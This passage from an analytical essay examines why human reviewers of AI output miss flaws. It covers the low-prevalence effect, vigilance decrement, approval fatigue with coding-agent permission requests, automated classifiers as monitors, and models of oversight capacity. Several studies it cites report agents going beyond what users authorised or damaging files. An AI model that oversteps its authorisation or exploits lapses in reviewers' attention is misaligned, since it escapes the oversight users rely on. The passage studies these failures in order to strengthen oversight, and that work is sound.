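Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list more attempts that failed to reduce the effect. Researchers used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, but this did not make the search more thorough or shrink the effect. Recording people on video improved detection in general, but the effect remained. These results are weaker evidence against the quitting account than they first seem, because someone can wait out a delay without searching. Similarly, a reviewer can wait a minute for a greyed-out "approve" button without checking the output.

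*Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct test, which removed the option of quitting. Some people watched 24 shapes drift across a screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw a target letter. Old shapes kept leaving and new ones kept arriving, so the search was never complete. Others searched a series of still displays, each shown for six seconds whatever they pressed. A target appeared in either 10% or 40% of the six-second periods. People missed more targets in the moving version overall, but making targets rarer raised the miss rate by a similar amount in both versions.

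In the second experiment, people looked for two letters at once, one rare and the other more common. They missed the rare letter more often, even though quitting early should have affected both equally, since nobody knew which one a display might contain.

The 2024 paper proposes a third account, in which people inspect only items that look enough like a target to pass a threshold, and a rare target is less likely to pass it. This would explain how people can fail to look at a target even when they have plenty of time. A longer search would then help only if people spent the extra time on items they would otherwise have ignored.

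The 2026 experiments support this idea. Participants searched for a T and an O, both rare, and the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target and ended by showing where it was. When all the extra targets were Ts, people became better at finding Ts but not Os. In a version with eye tracking, people found 75.6% of targets in blocks with extra trials and 68.0% in blocks without them. In both cases they looked at about 17 items before answering "absent", but they looked first at items resembling the letter they had seen most often. In two earlier experiments in the series, the extra trials had also made people search for longer, so quitting may still contribute.

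Attention may matter more than either threshold. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to people thinking about something else. *Errors in visual search* found that misses of clearly visible targets were almost entirely random, and concluded that such misses may be hard to reduce without more time and attention. If the misses are random, a second look can catch what the first one missed, as the search model assumes.

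Reviewers probably do all of these things, and an organisation that only sets a minimum checking time deals with one of them. A reviewer who has not come across an omitted lawsuit in a year may read a whole brief slowly without asking whether a lawsuit is missing.

### What reviewers learn from the flaws they find

Reviewers seldom hear about their misses, but they notice how long it took to find the flaws they found. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, tested whether the time people take to find targets affects when they give up. Their 38 participants searched 24 small broken rings for one with its gap at the top. To control how quickly people found the target, the program added it during an eye movement after either two or four seconds. Participants received no feedback. In the block where targets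 appeared after two seconds, people gave up on displays without a target about two-thirds of a second sooner than in the four-second block.

Learning from finds in this way is risky for reviewers, because the flaws they find are disproportionately the quick ones. In the earlier example, half of all flaws take five minutes to find on average and the other half take 50, so the overall average is 27.5 minutes. But if a reviewer stops after 12 minutes, the flaws they have found will have taken only 4.2 minutes on average, and they may conclude that flaws in these briefs are quick to find.

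Reviewers have the same trouble learning how often the AI is wrong, because an output with a missed flaw looks like a sound one. The following illustration is derived here from the checking formula rather than taken from a study. A reviewer believes that the error rate is *b* and checks every brief for the best time given that belief, κ·ln(b/q†). They therefore miss a share q†/b of the flaws. After a large batch of briefs, they take the share in which they found a flaw as their new estimate of the error rate:

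new believed rate = q(1 − q†/b)

The reviewer mistakenly treats the flaws found as all the flaws there were. The reviewer's believed error rate, *b*, stops changing when the new rate equals the old one, which means b² − qb + qq† = 0. This equation has a solution only if the AI's actual error rate, *q*, is at least four times the break-even rate, q†. The break-even rate for financial briefs is 0.85%, so the AI has to get at least 3.4% of them wrong for a solution to exist.

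Above that level the mistake does little harm, provided the reviewer starts with reasonable caution. With a true error rate of 10%, the reviewer's belief settles at 9.1%, the check lasts 11.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and flaws escape in 0.93% of briefs. A reviewer who starts out believing that the rate is 1% comes close to the same belief within four batches, because even a brief check turns up more flaws than they expected. But there is a tipping point at a starting belief of 0.93%. A reviewer who starts at 0.9% checks each brief for 18 seconds, finds flaws in 0.58% of them, and concludes that checking is a waste of time.

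No starting point is safe below 4q†. The table follows a reviewer who starts out correctly believing that 3% of briefs are flawed.

| Batch | Believed error rate | Checking time | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 6.3 min | 0.85% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 4.7 min | 1.2% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 3.8 min | 1.4% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 3.2 min | 1.6% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 2.6 min | 1.8% |
| 6 | 1.2% | 1.7 min | 2.1% |
| 7 | 0.88% | 0.2 min | 2.9% |
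| 8 | 0.12% | none | 3.0% |

Checking for 6.3 minutes would still save 6.4 minutes per brief compared with not checking. But someone who doesn't check finds no flaws, so nothing in this reviewer's own work will persuade them to start checking again. A more accurate AI therefore makes the finished work worse. This reviewer lets through fewer than one flawed brief in a hundred when the AI gets 10% wrong, but all three flawed briefs in a hundred when it gets 3% wrong.

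The threshold is much higher for flaws that are slow to find. For an omission that takes 50 minutes on average to find, the break-even rate is 8.5%, so a reviewer who learns this way will eventually stop looking for omissions unless at least a third of briefs have one.

Luck can also end the checking when the error rate is somewhat above the threshold. If 4% of briefs are flawed, the reviewer's belief settles at 2.8% in large batches. In a batch of only 100 briefs, though, the reviewer has a 23% chance of finding at most one flaw. That result puts the belief below the tipping point, here 1.2%, and the next batch will usually push it lower.

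A reviewer who knew their own detection curve could avoid this. After the first batch in the table, they would reason that finding flaws in 2.15% of briefs, with a check that catches 72% of flaws, implies an error rate of 3%. Most reviewers don't know their detection curve. But few revise their beliefs this mechanically, and most hear about some of their misses from clients or colleagues, so the threshold of 4q† is not a precise forecast.

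### When careful learning fails as well

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models someone who supervises a machine through a long series of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor has their own opinion about each case and wants to know whether the machine's is better, but they learn whether the machine was right only if they go ahead with the biopsy, a problem called verification bias. As a result, they can still fail to learn which of the two is better, even though they apply Bayes' rule correctly to every result they see.

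De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that how the supervisor fails depends on how often patients need a biopsy. If the machine is better than the supervisor and few patients need a biopsy, a supervisor who trusts the machine does one only when it recommends it. Because the disease is rare, most of those recommendations are false alarms, even from a good machine, and the supervisor never sees the many cases in which it was right to recommend nothing. Their trust falls until they rely on their own judgement again. They then see more cases in which the machine was right, and their trust recovers. This cycle never ends, so the supervisor keeps overruling a better machine from time to time.

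If the machine is worse and many patients need a biopsy, the supervisor may settle permanently on the belief that it is better, because they see the tumours it correctly flagged but not the ones it missed. Reviewers of AI outputs are in a similar position if they investigate only outputs that an automated check has flagged.

De Véricourt and Gurkan's supervisor can end up trusting the machine too little or too much. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) examine how each mistake affects the work as the AI gets better. In their model, a worker has a fixed number of hours to divide among projects. Each project takes some time to set up, the AI attempts it, and the worker spends time *t* reviewing and correcting the result. The project fails only if both the AI and the worker fail. The worker chooses *t* to complete as many successful projects as possible, given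 how good they think the AI is.

A worker who knows how good the AI is gets more done as it improves, spending less time reviewing each project and taking on more projects. If the worker underestimates the AI, output still rises, but more slowly. If they overestimate it by a large enough factor, output falls as the AI improves over part of its quality range, and can drop below what the worker would have achieved alone.

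To illustrate their formulas, suppose a worker has 100 hours, setting up a project takes one hour, and correcting a failed one takes another hour on average. Without AI, the worker completes 31.8 projects successfully. With an AI that succeeds 21% of the time, a worker who knows the success rate spends 48 minutes reviewing each project and completes 35.7 successfully. A worker who thinks the AI succeeds half the time sees no point in reviewing, so they get through 100 projects but complete only 20.6 successfully. If they still don't review, they won't get back to 31.8 until the AI succeeds 31.8% of the time by itself.

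In Qi and Wang's model, firms also have a reason to prefer slightly distrustful workers. The firm pays for the AI on every project and the worker doesn't, so the firm would like fewer projects and more review of each. If running the AI costs a fifth of what a successful project earns the firm, it does best when workers believe the AI fails 25% more often than it does.

Qi and Wang treat the worker's misperception of AI as fixed. They argue that people use AI for very different tasks, that new models arrive before anyone has got used to the old ones, and that verification bias hides some mistakes. Their model is theoretical, with no data on how far real workers misjudge AI. They cite a randomised experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools but still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time.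 A reviewer estimating how many flaws they have missed has much less to go on than those developers, who had direct experience of how long their work took.

### How feeling sure changes the search

A reviewer's confidence in an output usually goes with accuracy, so it is hard to tell whether people stop checking because they feel sure or because they are right. *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* (Desender, Boldt and Yeung, 2018) separated the two by asking people to judge the average colour of a group of shapes. Some judgements were difficult because the colours varied a lot, and others because the average was close to the middle. People were equally accurate on both kinds but less confident when the colours varied. When they could ask for more information before answering, they did so more often when the colours varied. So a reviewer who feels sure for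 a bad reason, such as a fluent summary, is likely to stop searching early.

Confidence also affects how people use the evidence in front of them. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (2020), Rollwage and colleagues asked people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, then showed them more dots before they gave a final answer. After a confident first judgement, people gave extra weight to new evidence that agreed with it, and their brain recordings showed almost no processing of evidence that disagreed. In drift-diffusion terms, a confident reviewer who keeps reading accumulates evidence with a bias towards their first judgement, so further reading mostly makes them more confident.

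Both experiments used simple displays and short decisions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied a task closer to reviewing, in which people had to judge an AI's answers to questions they knew little about. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and chose the questions so that its direct answer was right on three out of four.

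Participants got 71% of the questions right after talking to the model, up from 55% for their first answers but below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's direct answer. Half of them had first read model-written arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, though in an exploratory analysis it helped on the questions the model got wrong. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus for questioning the model well had no detectable effect.

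The second study gave people much more time and better sources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's reasoning and its answer, which was again right 75% of the time. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%, not a significant difference. The list may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave of participants, people with the list did slightly worse than the others. In a smaller second wave, where participants earned $15 for each correct answer, the two groups did about equally well.

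Twenty minutes of checking therefore produced no more correct answers than accepting everything GPT-4 wrote. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and also got 73% right. Their scores varied far more than those of the 106 participants who had seen the AI's answers, and the best two outscored all 106. The group is too small to show that seeing the answers held people back, but it shows that some non-experts could find out much more than the reviewers did.

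Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. That may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. It may also be that successful participants relied on their own knowledge when they had it and deferred to the model when they didn't, rather than catching its mistakes by questioning it. Relying on their own knowledge helps less as models become able to answer every question their reviewers can.

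The freelancers' confidence changed in a more worrying way than their accuracy. After their research, they were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when the answer was wrong and even when they were paid for being right. Their confidence rose more when the answer was right, so the research helped somewhat. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise on wrong answers to confirmation bias, suggesting that the freelancers became more confident whenever they found support for any part of GPT-4's reasoning.

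A reviewer who judges the strength of their evidence correctly can't become more confident in wrong answers on average. Their confidence should rise when they find no error, but among wrong answers, that rise is more than offset by the fall when they do find one. Suppose a reviewer starts out 75% confident and knows that their research exposes half of all wrong answers. Their confidence in a wrong answer will rise to 86% half of the time and fall to zero the other half, for an average of 43%.

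Confirmation bias is one explanation, but reviewers who overrate their own research would show the same effect without any bias towards the AI. If a reviewer thinks their research would expose 80% of wrong answers when it exposes only 10%, their average confidence in a wrong answer rises from 75% to 84%. This is the same mistake as assuming that an omission takes five minutes to find when it takes 50. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by asking participants, before they start their research, how likely it is to expose a wrong answer.

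## Allowing for fatigue and repeated approvals

We have assumed so far that the reviewer works as well on the hundredth output as on the first. In practice, people tire, fall behind, get used to clicking "approve" and learn how reliable the AI is. Any of these can raise the miss rate over a session or a year, but they have different effects on how long checks take, how many flaws the reviewer finds and how often the reviewer rejects sound outputs.

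### Four causes of weaker checks

Fatigue can slow the search. Suppose a tired analyst keeps rereading the same lines of a financial brief, so that the mean search time κ rises from 5 minutes to 10. The break-even error rate doubles from 0.85% to 10/590, or 1.7%. The analyst now finds less per minute, so should stop at a higher risk of a remaining flaw. But at a 10% error rate, the best check still lengthens from 12.3 minutes to 17.7, because the analyst needs more time to reach even this looser standard. The best check gets shorter only if the AI gets fewer than 3.4% of briefs wrong. An analyst who doesn't notice the slowdown and still stops after 12.3 minutes misses 29% of the flaws instead of 8.5%.

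Reviewers can also have more reason to save each minute, because other work is waiting, as in the queue model by Bartolucci and Vivo, or because checking has become unpleasant. If each minute of checking counts double, the break-even rate again rises to 1.7%, but the best length for a check falls to 8.9 minutes.

A reviewer who has approved hundreds of similar outputs may approve the next one out of habit, without reading it. Approving one brief in 11 this way doubles the escape rate, even if the analyst checks the others as carefully as before.

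Finally, the AI may have improved, and the reviewer may know it. If the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the best check shortens to 8.9 minutes, so a reviewer who shortens checks to that length is right to trust the AI more.

The table applies Lijo's formula to each case.

| Change | Checking time | Flaws found per 100 briefs | Miss rate | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 min | 9.2 | 8.5% | 0.85% |
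| Search takes twice as long | 17.7 min | 8.3 | 17% | 1.7% |
| Each minute costs double | 8.9 min | 8.3 | 17% | 1.7% |
| One brief in 11 approved unread | 12.3 min, or none | 8.3 | 17% | 1.7% |
| AI's error rate halves | 8.9 min | 4.2 | 17% | 0.85% |

The miss rate is the same for all four causes. A manager can identify the slower search from average checking times, and the unread briefs from the times of individual reviews, but can't use either to distinguish a reviewer who is short of time from one who has rightly come to trust the AI. The number of flaws found differs between those two, but without an independent audit, a manager who sees it fall can't tell which is the reason.

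Unlike the search model, the drift-diffusion model includes false alarms. The next table uses the same arbitrary time units as before, with a drift of 0.1 and bounds at 10 for the rested reviewer.

| Change | Flawed outputs approved | Sound outputs rejected | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 11.9% | 76 |
| Slower evidence (drift halved) | 26.9% | 26.9% | 92 |
| Costlier time (bounds halved) | 26.9% | 26.9% | 23 |
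| A quarter approved unread | 33.9% | 8.9% | 57 |
| More trust (start halfway to approval) | 35.6% | 3.2% | 79 if flawed, 44 if sound |

Reviewers raise more false alarms when they gather evidence more slowly or settle for less of it, and fewer when they approve out of habit or trust. Habit and trust are harder to tell apart, but habitual approvals should be nearly instant even when the request looks risky, whereas a reviewer who trusts the AI for good reason should slow down again on unfamiliar or dangerous requests.

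### The vigilance decrement

Psychologists have argued over similar explanations since 1948, when Norman Mackworth reported that people watching a clock-like dial for rare double jumps of its hand missed more of them after the first half hour. He found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove this decline, which later researchers called the vigilance decrement, but urging people to pay attention did nothing. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of work that followed.

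Watchers may lose some of their ability to tell a signal from background noise, they may demand stronger evidence before reporting one, or they may look away or daydream. A stricter standard and a wandering mind are easy to confuse because both reduce false alarms as well as correct detections. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) adds that the detection rate alone can't separate lost ability from a stricter standard, and that common tasks produce too few false alarms to help. When false alarms are close to zero, they can't fall much further, so a stricter standard looks like lost ability.

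Klein and Feltmate find some truth in every explanation. A meta-analysis of 42 studies from 1980 to 1992 found that the ability to tell signals from noise declined in most conditions. Researchers later reanalysed one large data set with a method that allows for lapses of attention, and found that the lapses explained the apparent loss of ability. An analysis of 30 studies attributed much of the decline to learning. Watchers expect too many signals at first and gradually come to report them about as often as they occur, which resembles justified trust.

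Some of the decline also seems to depend on how much the watcher has at stake. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* reports an experiment in which 18 people became less accurate over a ten-minute attention task when nothing was at stake, but their accuracy held steady when they faced a large loss. If they had lost the ability to detect the targets, higher stakes should not have restored it. However, the version with a loss always came second, so practice may have helped, and ten minutes is much shorter than a working day.

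Experts can speed up without an obvious loss of accuracy. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed how 360 specialists in England read mammograms from more than a million women. As the specialists read 200 cases in a row without a break of 20 minutes or more, their average reading time fell from 74 seconds to 55. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, while the share of cancers they detected showed no clear change. In part of the data, two specialists read the same batch in opposite orders, and both sped up and recalled fewer women, so easier cases at the end can't explain the pattern.

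Slower search doesn't fit these results, because readings got shorter. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the specialists searched for less time and became less willing to recall women with minimal signs of cancer, few of whom had it. Detection may still have worsened, since the reported confidence interval includes a fall of about a fifth in the odds of detecting a cancer over 200 cases. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found that detections fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases. These specialists also chose their own breaks and pace, which many people who review AI outputs can't do.

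### Anthropic's test of approval requests

Answering an AI agent's approval request takes much less time than reading a mammogram, and one person may answer hundreds in a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated classifier would by default decide which of the coding agent's actions could go ahead without asking the user on most individual and team plans. Anthropic supported the change partly with a comparison of human and automated approval, published in August 2026.

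Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve a command would have stopped 943.

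About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered at least 50 requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people. Fatigue could explain the drop, but testers who answered many requests may also have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to show the command. It also does not report the testers' response times or how many harmless commands they refused, which makes the four causes hard to separate.

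Learning could explain some of the fall. A tester who doesn't know how often requests are dangerous could use Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next request a 1 in 7 chance of being dangerous after five harmless ones and a 1 in 52 chance after 50. In real work, 1 in 52 would still justify careful reading. Suppose it takes half a minute on average to spot a dangerous command, and running one wastes ten hours. Reading is then worth the time if more than one request in 1,200 is dangerous. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so checking was worth less to them than to a real user, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Either way, fatigue can't easily explain why the figure started as low as 17%.

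Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% if 3% of requests were bad. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they still read some of what they are shown, which is evidence against general exhaustion. They could be approving permission requests out of habit, or out of justified trust, since commands may be dangerous far less often than users disagree with plans.

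Anthropic reported in an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised. It conceded that the classifier was arguably a step back for someone who approved every action carefully. The August comparison is with how people respond in practice, and a careful reviewer might do much better.

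People did better in an experiment with fewer requests and a larger share of bad ones. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Those who judged every action separately approved about 40% of the seven, whereas Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. An automated reviewer in Yan's study approved about 46%, so it did no better than people. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of fatigue, because Yan's participants had also practised on examples and read descriptions in plain language, and bad requests were common enough to avoid most of the low-prevalence effect.

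### Approving without looking

Many users have stopped answering permission requests at all. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that automatically allows some shell commands, and most of these rules are broad enough to permit almost anything. Each of these users removed hundreds of later checks with one decision, and that decision can't be detected from response times on the remaining requests.

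*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, 80 of which involved users who had turned on automatic approval. In 31 reports, the approval request showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. The paper concludes that too many uninformative requests drive people to allow everything. The reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because they leave out people who used it without trouble.

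Surveys suggest people often know they are checking less. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is accurate, they are giving riskier requests more attention, as they should under the search model. One interviewee said it was impossible to go through all the requests, which suggests a shortage of time. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

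Developers who review code carefully can still approve an agent's actions without checking them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer who reads every line of a diff may therefore approve the commands that produced it without reading them, even though a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

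Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents. If trust were the main reason for skipping review, the developers who knew of problems should have checked more closely. The finding doesn't mean that learning about problems makes people careless, since these developers may simply work in settings with more agents and more requests. But it does suggest that awareness of the risk is not enough to overcome habit or a shortage of time.

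### Seven months of code review

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied whether reviewers change over longer periods by following 400 people who reviewed agent-written code on GitHub in the first seven months of 2025. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had at the time. The table compares the least and most experienced groups.

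| Measure | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the remaining reviews, more than half in both groups, reviewers left comments without approving the change or requesting another version. The approval rate rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%, when Yu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each reviewer's history. About half of the reviewers became more likely to approve, and 28% became less likely. The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

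Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this best. Reviewers who approved more also commented less, and the researchers argue that people who had merely come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly as before. But under the search model, a reviewer who correctly believes there are fewer flaws should spend less time looking for them.

The number of comments also depends partly on how many flaws reviewers find. If the code improves, reviewers will comment less and approve more, even if their habits stay the same. In the brief example, lowering the AI's error rate from 10% to 8% would reduce the flaws found by an ideal reviewer by 22%, the same as the fall in comments.

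Several checks in the study make it less likely that better code fully explains the rise in approval, but none rules it out. Approval rose more clearly with a reviewer's own experience than with the calendar date, whereas better models should help everyone at about the same time. However, people who use an agent for months may also learn to give it clearer instructions and more suitable tasks, so the code they receive could improve with experience. The median size of the changes stayed about the same, which shows that they did not get shorter but not whether their quality improved.

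In the same repositories, approvals of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The contrast with agent-written pull requests could come from better agents or from a habit that people develop only with agents. Reviewers who worked with several agents became more approving of most of them by similar amounts. An improvement in just one agent is therefore less likely to explain the change, but improvements in several might, because developers updated all four main agents during 2025.

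The longer delays don't settle the question either, because they include time when nobody was looking at the code. A reviewer with a growing backlog might start later and then spend less time on each change, as the model predicts when reviewers' time is scarcer. To separate habit from justified trust, researchers would need to know how many flaws the approved changes contained. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be reasonable if the agents had improved. The study gives good evidence that approvals rose among these reviewers, but only weak evidence that habit was the reason.

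### When more requests let more danger through

If every review tires the reviewer, sending one more action for approval has a cost beyond the time it takes, because the reviewer will be less reliable on everything that follows. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with an automated guard that gives each proposed action a risk score, allows the low-scoring ones and sends the rest to a person. The person's reliability after ℓ requests is

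r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

where *C* is the person's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. After that, the probability of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20% after 65 requests and stays there.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard allows it or because a tired reviewer approves it. Sending more actions to the reviewer reduces the guard's mistakes but increases the reviewer's. Suppose the reviewer has begun to tire and ten dangerous actions are still to come. If reviewing one extra request first lowers the chance of catching each of them by two percentage points, the reviewer will miss 0.2 more dangerous actions on average. If the reviewer is still 90% reliable, sending the extra request is worthwhile only if it has more than a 22% chance of being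 dangerous.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, chosen to include many hard cases. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve without fitting it to measurements of people. The finding that too many requests can reduce safety follows from that assumption, and Turan presents it as a modelling result. The reviewer in the model is perfect when fresh, never recovers during a session and can't get worse after the 65th request. The best share of actions to send for review depends on all three assumptions, the guard's accuracy and the mix of actions. One person labelled the test actions and marked two-thirds as dangerous, a far higher share than an ordinary user would see.

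The available measurements don't resemble this curve. The breast-screening specialists showed no clear loss of detection over 200 cases, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Preserving the capacity of reviewers who start out that unreliable would prevent few misses. Yan's experiment also shows that people don't necessarily answer more carefully when they get fewer requests. Participants who set standing rules in advance answered an average of 10.9 approval requests instead of 18, but about 60% of the actions that went beyond the user's request still went ahead, mostly because participants approved them when asked.

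## Predicting which flaws get through and what they cost

Reviewers who stop early miss hard-to-find flaws far more often than easy ones. Suppose half the flaws in a set of financial briefs are easy, such as a column that doesn't add up, and take two minutes to find on average. The other half are hard, such as a figure from the wrong year's filing, and take 20. A reviewer who checks each brief for ten minutes finds 1 − exp(−10/2), or 99%, of the easy flaws and 1 − exp(−10/20), or 39%, of the hard ones. The reviewer misses 31% of all the flaws, and about 99% of those missed are hard ones.

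| Checking time | Easy flaws found | Hard flaws found | Miss rate | Hard flaws as a share of those missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 63% | 10% | 64% | 71% |
| 5 min | 92% | 22% | 43% | 90% |
| 10 min | 99% | 39% | 31% | 99% |
| 20 min | nearly all | 63% | 18% | nearly all |

Every minute and a half of checking doubles the odds that a flaw still in the brief is hard to find. Because 72% of the flaws found in ten minutes are easy to find, the reviewer's corrections give the opposite impression. Training new reviewers on past corrections would mostly teach them to find flaws that reviewers already catch.

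Reviewers are more likely to miss flaws that are hard to find, whether or not those flaws do much harm. But a flaw that is hard for the reviewer to see may also be hard for the reader to see, so it can do damage for longer before anyone notices. Suppose a missed easy flaw wastes 60 minutes, a missed hard one wastes 600, and the two kinds are equally common. The average flaw would waste 330 minutes if missed. But if 89 of every 90 flaws that reviewers miss are hard ones, the average missed flaw would waste 594. If hard flaws were mostly trivial, the missed flaws would instead do less harm than the average flaw.

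### Kinds of flaw that a check tends to miss

The search model suggests where to look for hard-to-find flaws, but it doesn't specify which flaws those are. A flaw takes a long time to find if nothing draws attention to it or if the usual way of checking seldom reaches it.

| Kind of flaw | Why a check misses it | Who has been tested |
|---|---|---|
| Silent flaw | No failed test or error message shows where to look | Programmers checking an agent's code |
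| Flaw late in the output | The reviewer stops before reaching it or hurries at the end | Programmers reviewing several files |
| Omission | The output contains nothing to challenge | AI reviewers |
| Flaw that only an outside source reveals | Rereading cannot expose it | AI graders |
| Second flaw after a first | The reviewer fixes the first and signs off | Radiologists |

Reviewers who read a ten-page report in order and stop after page six miss every flaw on the last four pages, however carefully they read the first six. The code-review experiment by Fregnan and colleagues partly fits this prediction. For one of the two bugs, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when the file containing it came last instead of first.

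*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that review doesn't fix omissions, based on lists of acceptable answers that language models write and then review. A reviewer can challenge an entry that doesn't belong but has nothing to challenge where an entry is missing. Suppose a list contains eight of the ten acceptable answers and four wrong ones. A perfect review removes the four wrong answers, raising the share of entries that belong from 67% to 100%, but the list still lacks two acceptable answers, however many times the review is repeated. In the paper's tests, even combined lists lacked nearly half of the acceptable answers. The argument applies to reviewers who only delete. A person who knows the subject can write down what a brief should contain before reading it, then check for omissions.

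Whether reviewers catch a flaw that can only be found with an outside source depends more on how they check than on how long they spend. *ContextRL* (2026) collected answers that an AI grader had confidently but wrongly approved, and people confirmed that 95.8% of them contained faulty reasoning or made-up content. AI graders recognised more of these errors when given more reference material. Human reviewers miss such flaws too. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted by two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. A reviewer can find an invented reference by looking it up, which takes a minute or two, but not by rereading the paper.

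In experiments with X-rays, readers who found one abnormality became more likely to miss another on the same image. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search." Despite the name, stopping early explains only part of the effect, because later studies found that readers often kept looking after they found the first abnormality.

Models of search disagree about whether finding one flaw in an AI output helps a reviewer find the next. The foraging rule has a searcher leave after too long without a find, so finding one flaw keeps the reviewer going. With a fixed time limit, repairing that flaw uses up minutes the reviewer could have spent looking for another. Suppose a brief contains two wrong figures, each of which takes five minutes to find on average. A reviewer who searches for ten minutes, not counting repairs, misses at least one of them in 25% of such briefs, while a reviewer who corrects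 one and signs off always leaves the other. Stopping after one correction is usually a mistake, because a brief with one known flaw is more likely than average to contain others.

### A test with silent flaws in code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice silent flaws when a coding agent's work passes its checks. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several said they noticed their own lapses only afterwards. One had stopped paying attention until the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

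In the main study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks. The agent wrote one function per task, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained a silent flaw but passed the automatic checks. In the last two, it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants had to get a passing result before handing in their work, so the study can't show how often they would have submitted visibly failing code if allowed to.

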